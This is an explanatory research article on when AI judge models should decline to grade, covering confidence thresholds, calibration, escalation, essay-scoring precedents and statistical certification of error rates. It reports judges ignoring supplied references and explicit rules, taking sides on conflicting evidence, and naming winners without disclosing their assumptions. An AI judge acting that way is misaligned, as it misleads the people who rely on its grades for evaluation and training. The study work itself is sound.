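# When an AI evaluator should decline to grade, and how to train it to

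## What it means for a judge to decline

Companies and researchers now use language models to grade the output of other language models, because human graders are slow and expensive and answer keys don't work for open-ended prose. A model that does this grading is a *judge*, and the grade it returns is its *verdict*. Most judges return a verdict on every item. A judge *declines* when it returns no verdict because it can't give a reliable one.

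Suppose a model has written a treatment plan for a patient with a rare metabolic disease, and the plan hinges on a drug dose that the judge has no means of checking. The judge could return any of these:

- pass: the plan is correct
- fail: the plan contains an error
- a tie, if the judge is comparing two plans: neither is better
- a middling score, say 3 out of 5: the plan is partly good
- decline: no verdict

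Everything on that list except the last is a claim about the plan, and a specialist could show it to be false. It is tempting to treat the tie or the 3 as a polite "don't know", but whoever averages the scores later will read a 3 as a mediocre plan. If the dose would kill the patient, the plan was not mediocre. (A judge may also refuse to process an item because its content looks harmful. That is a *safety refusal*, and it can happen on items the judge could have graded perfectly well.)

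Judges are used both to evaluate AI models and to train them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes judges that score, rank or classify AI outputs in evaluations, and criticizes evaluators for rarely reporting the judge's reliability alongside the benchmark results. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses judges for both purposes in one experiment. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B supplied the rewards while policies trained on medical and scientific questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the finished policies. A wrong verdict from the larger model would distort a reported score, but a wrong verdict during training is arguably worse because it pushes the policy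 towards a bad answer.

A judge that must always answer will sometimes guess, and its guesses look like any other verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, exposed some of this guessing by swapping the order of the two answers in each comparison. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. One of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts after the swap, and the weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32%. Only the order of the answers had changed, so order decided those verdicts. An evaluator who ran each comparison once would have recorded an ordinary "A" or "B" with no sign that it depended on order.

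Asking the model again doesn't help much either. When Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-1.7B five times per item and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

### Coverage, error and confidence

To decline on the right items, a judge needs some number that tends to be low when its verdict is wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) writes the rule like this:

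$$(f, c)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \lambda \\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the verdict on item $x$, and $c(x)$ is the judge's *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 meant to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. The *threshold* is $\lambda$, and $\emptyset$ means the judge declines.

A judge's verdict is correct if it matches the *reference label*. In *Trust or Escalate*, this label is the majority opinion of human annotators. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which applies the same kind of rule to judges marking answers right or wrong, uses human labels of whether the answer is factually correct. These standards can give different results, because a judge can agree with most annotators about an answer when the majority is wrong.

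Here are ten invented items, sorted by confidence, with the effect of two thresholds.

| Item | Confidence | Verdict matches reference label? | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | verdict | verdict |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | verdict | verdict |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | verdict | verdict |
| 4 | 0.90 | yes | verdict | verdict |
| 5 | 0.85 | no | verdict | decline |
| 6 | 0.80 | yes | verdict | decline |
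| 7 | 0.70 | yes | decline | decline |
| 8 | 0.65 | no | decline | decline |
| 9 | 0.60 | yes | decline | decline |
| 10 | 0.55 | no | decline | decline |

*Coverage* is the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict. The *accepted error rate* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. With no threshold, the judge grades all ten items and gets three wrong, so coverage is 100% and the error rate is 30%. With a threshold of 0.75, it grades six and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and the error rate is about 17%. With a threshold of 0.90, it grades four and gets none wrong, so coverage is 40% and the error rate is 0%.

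But the judge also withholds correct verdicts. At 0.75 it withholds four verdicts, two of which (items 7 and 9) were right. At 0.90 it withholds six, three of which were right. Whether the improvement justifies losing those verdicts depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with a missing one. Ten items are also far too few to rely on, since relabelling one of the top four would raise the error rate at 0.90 from zero to 25%.

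A judge's confidence can be assessed for calibration and, separately, for discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a judge is well calibrated, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. The judge in the table is miscalibrated even on average, with a mean confidence of 0.785 and an accuracy of 0.70. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half). The table's seven right verdicts and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

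A judge can easily have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Subtracting 0.085 from every confidence in the table makes the average match the accuracy, but the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 0.81. A judge that reports 0.70 on all ten items has confidence that exactly matches its accuracy, but it is useless for declining because any threshold keeps all ten verdicts or none. Discrimination determines how much a judge can reduce its error by declining at a given coverage. Calibration matters when someone wants to read a threshold of 0.9 as "at least 90% likely to be right" without checking it against labelled items.

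### Where a declined item goes

When a judge returns $\emptyset$, someone still has to produce a benchmark score or a reward. They can handle the missing grade in four ways.

When a judge declines to grade an item, the evaluation can drop it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, when the judge is unsure, the system searches the web and grades again. If the judge is still unsure, the system excludes the item from automated evaluation. According to the paper, the system "flags the instance for human review", but a footnote explains that no human review takes place. The resulting score covers only the items the judge could handle, which may well be the easier ones.

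They can *escalate* it, meaning pass it to a stronger judge, a search tool or a human. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* escalates items to a web search and can still drop them afterwards.

They can fill the gap with a default value, which often happens by accident in the code that reads the judge's output. Yang and colleagues also ran debates between pairs of judges. If their program couldn't read a judge's first-round output, it recorded "A", and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Some pairings appeared to gain more than 30 percentage points of accuracy between the first round and the last. But the program had saved neither the raw outputs nor a record of which ones it had failed to read, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from replacing bad defaults. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a reason to keep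 better logs. A default value would hide a judge's decision to decline in the same way it hides unreadable output, though the two aren't quite the same.

Or they can report the item as ungraded and publish the number of ungraded items beside the score. Of the four options, only this one automatically shows how many items the judge declined, though someone who drops, escalates or fills in items can publish that number too.

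### Essay scoring got there first

Testing companies had to decide when to withhold a machine's grade well before language models graded each other. Their machines grade students, so they are not judges in the sense used here, but the decision is the same.

The best-documented case is e-rater, the essay-scoring engine of ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams. It combines measures of features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation into a score. ETS's *About the e-rater Scoring Engine* acknowledges that the engine cannot read, so an essay can have the features of good writing without being good. ETS learned some of the ways this happens by inviting people to try to fool the engine. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that the research led ETS to add flags for a kind of repetition, and essays with those flags go straight to human raters without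 an e-rater score. According to ETS's *How the e-rater Engine Works*, the engine also flags off-topic or inconsistent responses so that they can be reviewed.

*Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) reports how often essays were flagged in a set of more than 2 million from a high-stakes English test. A human reads each essay first and removes the gibberish, which is 0.47% of the total. The scoring engine then flags about another 1%, which go to a human. Nearly all of these (0.95% of essays) differ too much from the essays used to build the scoring model, for instance in length or vocabulary. Another 0.06% cause trouble for an internal component such as the parser, and 0.02% don't look like English.

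The essays flagged as unlike the training essays received an average score of 2.65 on a scale of 0 to 5, against roughly 1 for essays caught by the engine's other flags. Yoon and colleagues say this flag is deliberately cautious and sometimes catches reasonable essays. This may be *over-declining*, withholding verdicts that would have been reliable, but the average score can't establish it, because the machine might still misgrade a good essay. The test is whether the machine and a human would have disagreed on the flagged essays.

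Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, tested whether e-rater's advisory flags detect the responses that the machine is likely to score differently from human raters. On three of the four writing tasks, the researchers found relatively little scoring difficulty. Some flags detected these responses more consistently than others, so each flag has to be validated separately.

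Yoon and colleagues report a similar test on a different ETS engine, which scores spoken English in a practice exam. They added a filter to flag recordings that the speech recogniser had probably garbled. Among 1,775 responses that humans could score, machine and human scores differed by an average of 0.83 points for flagged responses and 0.48 for unflagged ones, on a scale of 1 to 4. The filter was therefore catching responses that the engine tended to score less accurately, but 4% of the scorable responses now got no score because this exam had no human raters to send them to.

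Flags like these detect signs that a machine's score may disagree with a human's. A more direct approach is to predict the disagreement itself. ETS's patent *Systems and methods for treatment of aberrant responses* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does both. It first screens out essays with known problems, such as heavy repetition or copying from the question. A second model then estimates how far the machine's score would fall from a human's, and flags the essay for human review if the predicted gap is large.

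Texas has done something close to this. In spring 2024, a scoring engine graded 9.69 million responses to the state's reading and language arts tests, and 28.2% then went to human raters, whose scores replaced the engine's. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), about 10% of all responses went to humans as a random check, 2% because they had unusual features, and 16% because the engine's score had low confidence. A statistical model, trained to predict whether the engine's score would match the final human one, determined that confidence. The low-confidence responses were harder for humans to score as well as for the engine, but especially for the engine. On short answers, the engine matched human scores about 15 percentage points less often in the low-confidence group than in the random sample, while two humans matched each other about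 6 points less often.

The engine reported its confidence as a percentile, and the threshold was the 10th. This keeps the ranking and throws away the probability. A bottom tenth exists whether the engine is struggling or doing brilliantly, so the rule roughly fixes coverage and lets the accepted error rate fall where it may. (The low-confidence share came out at 16% because the engine was refitted partway through, and each version flagged its own bottom tenth.)

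Texas also used a default value. Essays of eight words or fewer, which made up 9.6% of essays in grade 3, received a 0 and no human score. This is easier to defend than a default "A" because the 0 is a judgment made by rule. The state had decided that essays this short fail the rubric's minimum requirements.

### Letting a judge say "Unknown"

Anthropic's 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends giving the judge "a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to grade, to avoid hallucinations (invented grounds for a verdict). The guide also recommends checking judges closely against human experts and writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It doesn't specify how an "Unknown" should affect the final score.

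For the treatment plan with the uncheckable dose, this is clearly better than forcing a pass or fail. It is less clear that judges will use the option only when they should. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested question-answering models rather than judges. They added "Unknown" as a third option to true/false logic questions that all had definite answers, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the option and asked those same questions again, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. Using an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the extra option changed little.

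Marking answers right or wrong resembles answering true/false questions, so the effect could plausibly carry over to judges, though this experiment can't confirm it. The questions the models avoided were harder for them, since the 66% compares with an average of about 79% on the full set without the extra option. A judge that is right 66% of the time also gets about a third of its verdicts wrong, and many users would rather go without such verdicts. Whether these were good abstentions depends on the error rate the user will accept, but a bare "Unknown" gives the user no way to set that rate. The model has applied a threshold that nobody chose and that the wording of the prompt can shift.

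## Which items a judge should decline, and whether judges do

A bare "Unknown" also omits the reason, which matters to whoever handles the item next. A judge could decline to grade the treatment plan for four reasons, each requiring a different fix.

| Ground for declining | In the treatment plan | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks knowledge | The judge doesn't know the safe dose of the drug | A stronger judge, or a search for the prescribing information |
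| Evidence is missing | The safe dose depends on the patient's kidney function, and the judge doesn't have the test results | Retrieving the results |
| The evidence conflicts | The judge has two good trials of the drug, and they disagree about whether it works | Reporting the conflict, since nothing is missing |
| The criteria allow several grades | The rubric rewards both thoroughness and brevity, and the plan is thorough but long | Rewriting the rubric, or reporting a range of grades |

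Lacking knowledge and lacking evidence are easy to confuse because looking something up can fix either one. A stronger judge might know the dose without looking it up, but no judge can work out a patient's kidney function from a plan that doesn't mention it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of a code patch, which someone has to run before anyone can tell whether it works. With the conflicting trials, the judge already has the existing evidence, so fetching more of the literature won't settle the matter, though a better trial might one day.

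### When the judge doesn't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (2025) found that a judge's agreement with human annotators depended heavily on whether the judge could answer the question itself. Its verdicts were therefore least useful on the hardest questions, and a weak judge will do worse the further the model it grades exceeds it in ability. Giving the judge a human-written reference answer largely removed this dependence, but a reference answer it wrote itself helped only on questions it could already answer.

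Giving the judge a good reference answer has its own problems. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that it leaves out. Some judges also ignore the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this by deliberately giving 13 judges wrong references. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They wrote one candidate answer to match each reference, then asked the judge whether a candidate was correct according to the reference it was given. The judge can answer without knowing anything about football, just by checking whether two names are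 the same.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the original references and 49.8%, about chance level, with randomly chosen wrong ones. Scores fell most when the candidate answer matched the wrong reference, because the judges often rejected it anyway.

The judges could make the comparison. When the wrong reference was a judge's own mistaken answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was also larger for famous names than for obscure ones, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These results suggest that the judges put their own knowledge above the reference. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

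Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of judges, but their results suggest it mostly affects older judges and judges without built-in reasoning. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

A judge also shouldn't necessarily follow a reference that looks wrong, because answer keys contain errors and facts change after someone writes the key. A judge that rejects "Joyce John II" is right about the facts but hasn't done what the benchmark's owner asked, which was to grade against the reference. The most useful response would be to decline to grade the item and flag the reference. The judges in this experiment had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have declined if they could.

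### When the evidence is missing or points both ways

Some fact-checking datasets have labels for claims that the evidence can't settle. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, uses "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". A judge that returns "conflicting" hasn't declined in the strict sense, because it has returned a verdict that could be right or wrong. But it has avoided taking a side and given the reason, which "Unknown" doesn't do. (The label isn't always the judge's own choice. In the system that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined, 18 of 33 "not enough information" verdicts came from a rule that overrode the judge.)

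Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether judges use these labels when they should. The judges checked claims rather than grading another model's output, but marking an answer right or wrong against supplied evidence is much the same task. Xu used 285 AVeriTeC claims, including 150 with the reference label "conflicting" and 35 with "not enough evidence". Each judge received all the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected for the claim, so it couldn't have missed one side because of a poor search.

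One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. According to the evidence, masks don't do this to healthy people, but the evidence includes a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. The reference label is "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted" by majority vote, with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) took a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Xu also tested four newer judges individually, and each took a side on between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims. The table gives the share for each judge.

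| Judge | Conflicting claims, full instructions | Conflicting claims, labels only | Claims without enough evidence, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | not tested | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |

The full instructions strongly encouraged the judges to label mixed cases "conflicting". They listed four conditions for choosing that label, told the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When the prompt only named the four labels with a brief explanation of each, all four judges took a side on roughly 60% of the conflicting claims. The full instructions also led to fewer false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims, so they didn't work by making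 the judges use the label indiscriminately.

A judge *under-declines* when it gives verdicts it should have withheld. Ling and colleagues found the opposite fault in their true/false experiment, where models chose "Unknown" on about a third of questions that had definite answers. Both results can hold if a model's use of such options depends on the wording and the choices offered as well as on the evidence, and both experiments suggest that it does.

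*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges grading answers about images made uneven use of the option to decline. When the prompt allowed "N/A" for items that were impossible to assess, some judges used it on more than half of the items with certain kinds of corruption. When they gave a score anyway, the scores were as unreliable as they were without that option.

Xu tested whether the judges had overlooked the conflicts or had been able to see them and taken a side anyway. Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, with no mention of verdicts, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quoted passage required for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported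 a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Xu set aside the other two judges' results because, in the new conversation, those judges recognised only about 55% of the conflicts that they had labelled "conflicting" the first time.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could detect most of the conflicts they had ignored. It doesn't show that they had detected those conflicts while writing the verdict, because the follow-up question directly raised the issue.

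Making the judge list the evidence on each side before deciding reduces errors on conflicting claims, but it can add errors on one-sided claims. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate on conflicting claims fell from 29.3% to 18.0% (17 fewer errors), while its rate of false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20% (11 more errors). For gpt-oss-120b, the same step removed 14 errors and added none. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still took a side on a conflicting claim, their lists contained evidence against that side about two thirds of the time.

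Majority voting hid some conflicts too. In 13 of the 27 panel errors with a complete set of votes, one judge had avoided taking a side and the other two outvoted it. Returning "conflicting" whenever any judge chose it would have cut the panel's rate of these errors to 10.0%, but accuracy on one-sided claims would have fallen from 78% to 67%.

All of these error rates assume that AVeriTeC's labels are right, but nobody has independently re-checked the "conflicting" ones. Xu planned to do so but stopped after a trial round in which two reviewers labelled 20 claims using the same written rubric. One reviewer marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. If people can't agree on which claims are conflicting, some of the judges' errors may be reasonable verdicts. For example, many doctors would presumably call the claim about face masks refuted. The evidence for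 the effect of the instructions is stronger, because the judges changed their behaviour on the same claims whether or not the labels are right.

Xu also switched off or minimised the judges' reasoning. Judges that reason at length may do better, as they do when the problem lies in the grading criteria.

### When the criteria don't settle the grade

A separate check in Xu's trial round found that 9 of the 20 claims had no definite truth condition. Several used a word like "secure" or "unfair" without saying what would count, so evidence can't settle them. Grading criteria can have the same defect. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions disagree about what that term means, so the judge has to pick one reading to return a score. Ambiguous criteria can also lead human experts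 to different scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 because the marking rules allow two readings.

A rubric can also fail to determine a winner even when each criterion is clear. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" Answer A offers walking or the bus and mentions cost, and answer B recommends one option in a few words. Of the rubric's four criteria, A passes "names two travel options" and "mentions travel cost", while B passes "selects one option" and "uses at most 12 words". A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its criteria carry 70% of the weight, and B wins by the same margin if A's criteria carry 30%. Because the rubric doesn't specify weights, a judge that names a winner has added a preference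 of its own.

Their test for whether a rubric supports a verdict considers every weighting that the rubric permits. Let $x$ be the list of differences between A's score and B's on each criterion, and let $W$ be the set of permitted weightings $w$. Then the verdict is

$$
r(x) = \begin{cases} \text{A} & \text{if } \min_{w \in W} w^\top x > 0 \\ \text{B} & \text{if } \max_{w \in W} w^\top x < 0 \\ \text{no winner} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
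$$

For the campus answers, $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and the weighted difference runs from $-0.4$ to $0.4$, so the rubric supports neither answer.

Pan and colleagues then tested judges with an even simpler rule, under which a winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The prompt told the judges which answer was better on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the answers. Six open-weight judges, running without a reasoning step, made no mistakes when one answer won under this rule or the two were equal. But when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. Whenever a judge picked the same answer in both presentation orders, it picked the one that was better on more criteria, although the prompt had explicitly forbidden that method.

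Reasoning almost eliminated violations of the rule. Three judges with reasoning switched on broke it in 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, using the full text of the answers, and never named a winner when given the rule. When the prompt didn't say how to resolve trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases (44%), and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption it had made. The required output format changed along with the instructions, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a strong judge can evidently follow a rule for declining, but often won't come up with one if the prompt doesn't provide it.

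The rule helps only if the judge scores the criteria as people would. On 23 pairs of answers where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts, even with the rule. In those 16 attempts, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which contained no conflict.

When a rubric leaves a comparison undecided, the remedy is to state how its criteria trade off. In a large set of comparisons that people had scored on four criteria, the simple rule decided 78.0% of pairs. Requiring each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight raised this to 80.5%. The additional verdicts disagreed with the human rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the simple rule's verdicts. Both rates are low, but the stated weights evidently didn't quite match the ones people used.

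In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges could answer that a criterion didn't apply or that they couldn't assess it. The language-model judges gave these answers mostly on one criterion, a chatbot's recovery from errors. Perhaps many of the dialogues contained no errors to recover from. If so, rewording that criterion would help more than sending the dialogues to a stronger judge.

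### When the reference label is arbitrary

If the criteria allow several grades, the reference label is unreliable too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when evaluators ignore this. A person rating a comment for toxicity may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions. Evaluators usually make each rater choose one, combine the raters' choices into a reference label, and rank judges by how often they match it.

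Forcing raters to choose one label hides how many would accept either. Suppose 100 people rate a comment, and 60 choose "toxic" and 40 choose "not toxic". If everyone is certain, 60 people accept "toxic". But the totals would be the same if 40 people accepted only "toxic", 20 accepted only "not toxic", and 40 accepted either and split evenly when forced to choose. In that case, 80 people accept "toxic". A moderator who removes any comment that at least 70% of people would accept as "toxic" would remove this one only in the second case, but can't tell from the totals which case it is.

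Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people rate, we can infer which grades people find acceptable from their forced choices only if raters have instructions for what to do when several grades seem right. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option defined as "both are reasonable" is enough.

Judges also differ from people, and from each other, in how they choose when several grades seem right. A judge can therefore agree with people about which grades are acceptable and still score badly against the reference labels. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing full sets of acceptable grades. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by the fuller comparison but second to last by the standard method.

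The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on how often a person who chose one grade would also have accepted the other. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers tried a range of assumed rates. When the rate was below about 20% to 30%, one forced-choice measure, which compares the spread of human grades with the spread of the judge's, selected judges that were nearly as good. Measures that compare single labels did worse even at low rates. An evaluator can estimate the rate by asking people for both kinds of rating on a small sample, and 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

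A judge could likewise report every grade it finds acceptable. For the thorough but long treatment plan, "2 or 4, depending on how much brevity matters" is more useful than a 3.

### Whether one confidence number is enough

One could object that a judge doesn't need any of these distinctions to decide when to decline, because a single confidence threshold would catch every case. A judge with accurate confidence would report a low number if the reference label is "conflicting", since "refuted" doesn't match it, and also if it didn't know the dose or lacked the kidney results.

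This would work for a judge with accurate confidence, but Xu's panel didn't have it on conflicting claims. Its average confidence was 0.902 when it wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, and 0.933 when it correctly took a side on a one-sided claim. Its confidence was well calibrated on one-sided claims, so it wasn't overconfident in general. The panel's confidence seems to have reflected how strongly the evidence leaned, which a judge can estimate correctly even when it shouldn't take a side.

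Raising the threshold to 0.90 helps somewhat. The panel would have withheld 12 of its 28 unjustified verdicts, but also 13 of its 78 correct ones. It would still have issued the other 16 unjustified verdicts, including the one about face masks.

Xu also tried adding information about the structure of the evidence, using a separate model to split each claim into parts and note whether the evidence on each part was mixed. Confidence alone separated verdicts on conflicting claims from other verdicts with an AUROC of 0.69, and adding this information raised it to 0.78. But it didn't clearly improve the rule for declining. When the panel took a side on about 28% of claims, its accepted error rate was 20.0% with both signals and 20.7% with confidence alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

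A judge has to give its reason for declining an item along with its confidence, because even an accurate confidence score wouldn't show what to do with the item next. A web search, the remedy in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, might find the drug dose, but it won't reconcile the two trials or decide how much brevity is worth. When the criteria allow two grades, there is no single correct grade for the confidence to refer to. A judge that puts 50% on each may have no idea which is right, or may have established that both are. A search might help in the first case, but the second needs a better rubric.

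## Setting the threshold for declining

Whatever a judge's reason for doubt, someone has to choose the confidence below which it declines. One way to do this is to compare costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a correct verdict costs nothing, and declining costs $d$. A verdict with confidence $c$ has a probability of $1-c$ of being wrong, so its expected cost is also $1-c$. The judge should give the verdict when

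$$1 - c \le d, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad c \ge 1 - d$$

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a specialist charges 20 dollars to grade a treatment plan, and a wrong verdict does 100 dollars of damage. Then $d = 20/100 = 0.2$, and the judge should decline when its confidence is below 0.8. At a confidence of 0.7, a verdict would do 30 dollars of damage on average, so the specialist is cheaper. At 0.9, the average damage would be 10 dollars, so the judge should grade the plan itself.

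The cost of declining, $d$, depends on where the item goes next. If it goes to a web search that costs a fraction of a cent, the judge should decline much more readily. A judge choosing between "right" and "wrong" always has a confidence of at least 0.5 in the more likely verdict, so it should never decline if $d$ is above 0.5.

Wrong verdicts also differ in how much harm they do. Passing a dangerous treatment plan, for example, is worse than failing a good one. Suppose a wrong pass has a loss of 1, a wrong fail has a loss of 0.25, and declining has a loss of 0.1. If $p$ is the probability that the plan is correct, passing it has an expected loss of $1-p$, which is at most 0.1 when $p \ge 0.9$. Failing it has an expected loss of $0.25p$, which is at most 0.1 when $p \le 0.4$. The judge should therefore pass the plan when $p$ is above 0.9, fail it when $p$ is below 0.4, and decline in between.

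Setting the threshold this way treats confidence as the probability that a verdict is right, so it goes wrong when the judge is miscalibrated. If verdicts with 0.8 confidence are right only 60% of the time, and a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.4. The judge should have declined if the penalty for declining was 0.2.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested a close relative of Chow's rule on judges that pick the better of two answers. To keep the error rate from exceeding 10%, they accepted only verdicts with confidence above 0.90. With calibrated confidence, the error rate would have been below 10%, because every accepted verdict would have had less than a 10% chance of being wrong. But the error rate exceeded 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and reached 25.1% in the worst one.

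An evaluator can try to correct its confidence, or use it only to rank the verdicts rather than as a probability. In the second approach, the evaluator checks a set of labelled items and counts the errors above each possible threshold.

### Certifying an error rate

The counting method goes like this:

1. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The failure probability is the risk that an unluckily easy calibration set leads to a threshold whose true error rate is above $\alpha$.
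2. List the candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, count the verdicts on the calibration set with at least that much confidence ($n$) and the wrong ones among them ($k$).
4. Work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given those counts.
5. Start with the strictest candidate and move down the list. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Step 4 uses an exact binomial bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound:

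$$R^+ = \max\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ verdicts if each has probability $R$ of being wrong. So $R^+$ is the highest true error rate at which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is at least $\delta$. A candidate passes if $R^+ \le \alpha$.

If the judge's true error rate is $R$, the probability that it makes no errors in $n$ accepted verdicts is $(1-R)^n$. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence therefore requires $0.95^n \le 0.05$. Since $0.95^{58} = 0.0510$ and $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$, this takes 59 accepted verdicts without an error. It takes 93 with one error and 124 with two. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 without an error. If the judge is confident about only a tenth of the items, someone has to label about 590 items to get 59 accepted verdicts.

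Here is an invented calibration set of 500 labelled items, with both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ set to 5%.

| Threshold | Verdicts | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Passes alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.2% | yes |
| 0.98 | 130 | 2 | 1.5% | 4.8% | yes |
| 0.96 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% | no |
| 0.94 | 260 | 6 | 2.3% | 4.5% | yes |
| 0.92 | 330 | 14 | 4.2% | 6.6% | no |
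| 0.90 | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 8.3% | no |

The procedure stops at 0.96 and selects a threshold of 0.98, which gives 26% coverage. It does not test 0.94, which would have passed and doubled the coverage.

Stopping early makes the search safe. Some candidates may be bad, meaning their true error rates are above 5%. The procedure can only end on a bad candidate if the strictest bad one passes, and the bound limits the probability of that to 5%. If any passing threshold could be chosen, every row would add another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck. Testing candidates in a fixed order like this is called *fixed-sequence testing*.

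The main alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates and lets the evaluator choose any that pass. With six candidates, each must pass at a failure probability of 0.83%, and none of the rows above does.

Fixed-sequence testing needs to start at a threshold with enough verdicts above it to pass, and the evaluator should choose that threshold before looking at the errors. If the first candidate has only 40 verdicts above it, it fails even with no errors, and the procedure ends there.

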